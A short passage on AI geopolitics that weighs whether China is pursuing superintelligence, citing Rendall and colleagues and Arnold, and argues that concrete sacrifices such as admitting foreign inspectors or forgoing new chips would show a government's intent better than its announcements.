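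If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, it is the leading AI state that comes closest to forgoing it. But according to Arnold, China's leading companies describe their work as part of a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government can want the best AI for its factories and armed forces without pursuing superintelligence, and it could change its aim without telling anyone.

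If a government really decided to forgo advanced AI, what it gave up would probably be clearer evidence than what it announced. For example, it might let foreign inspectors into its data centres, stop buying the newest chips, or turn down a project that its own companies were able and willing to build.
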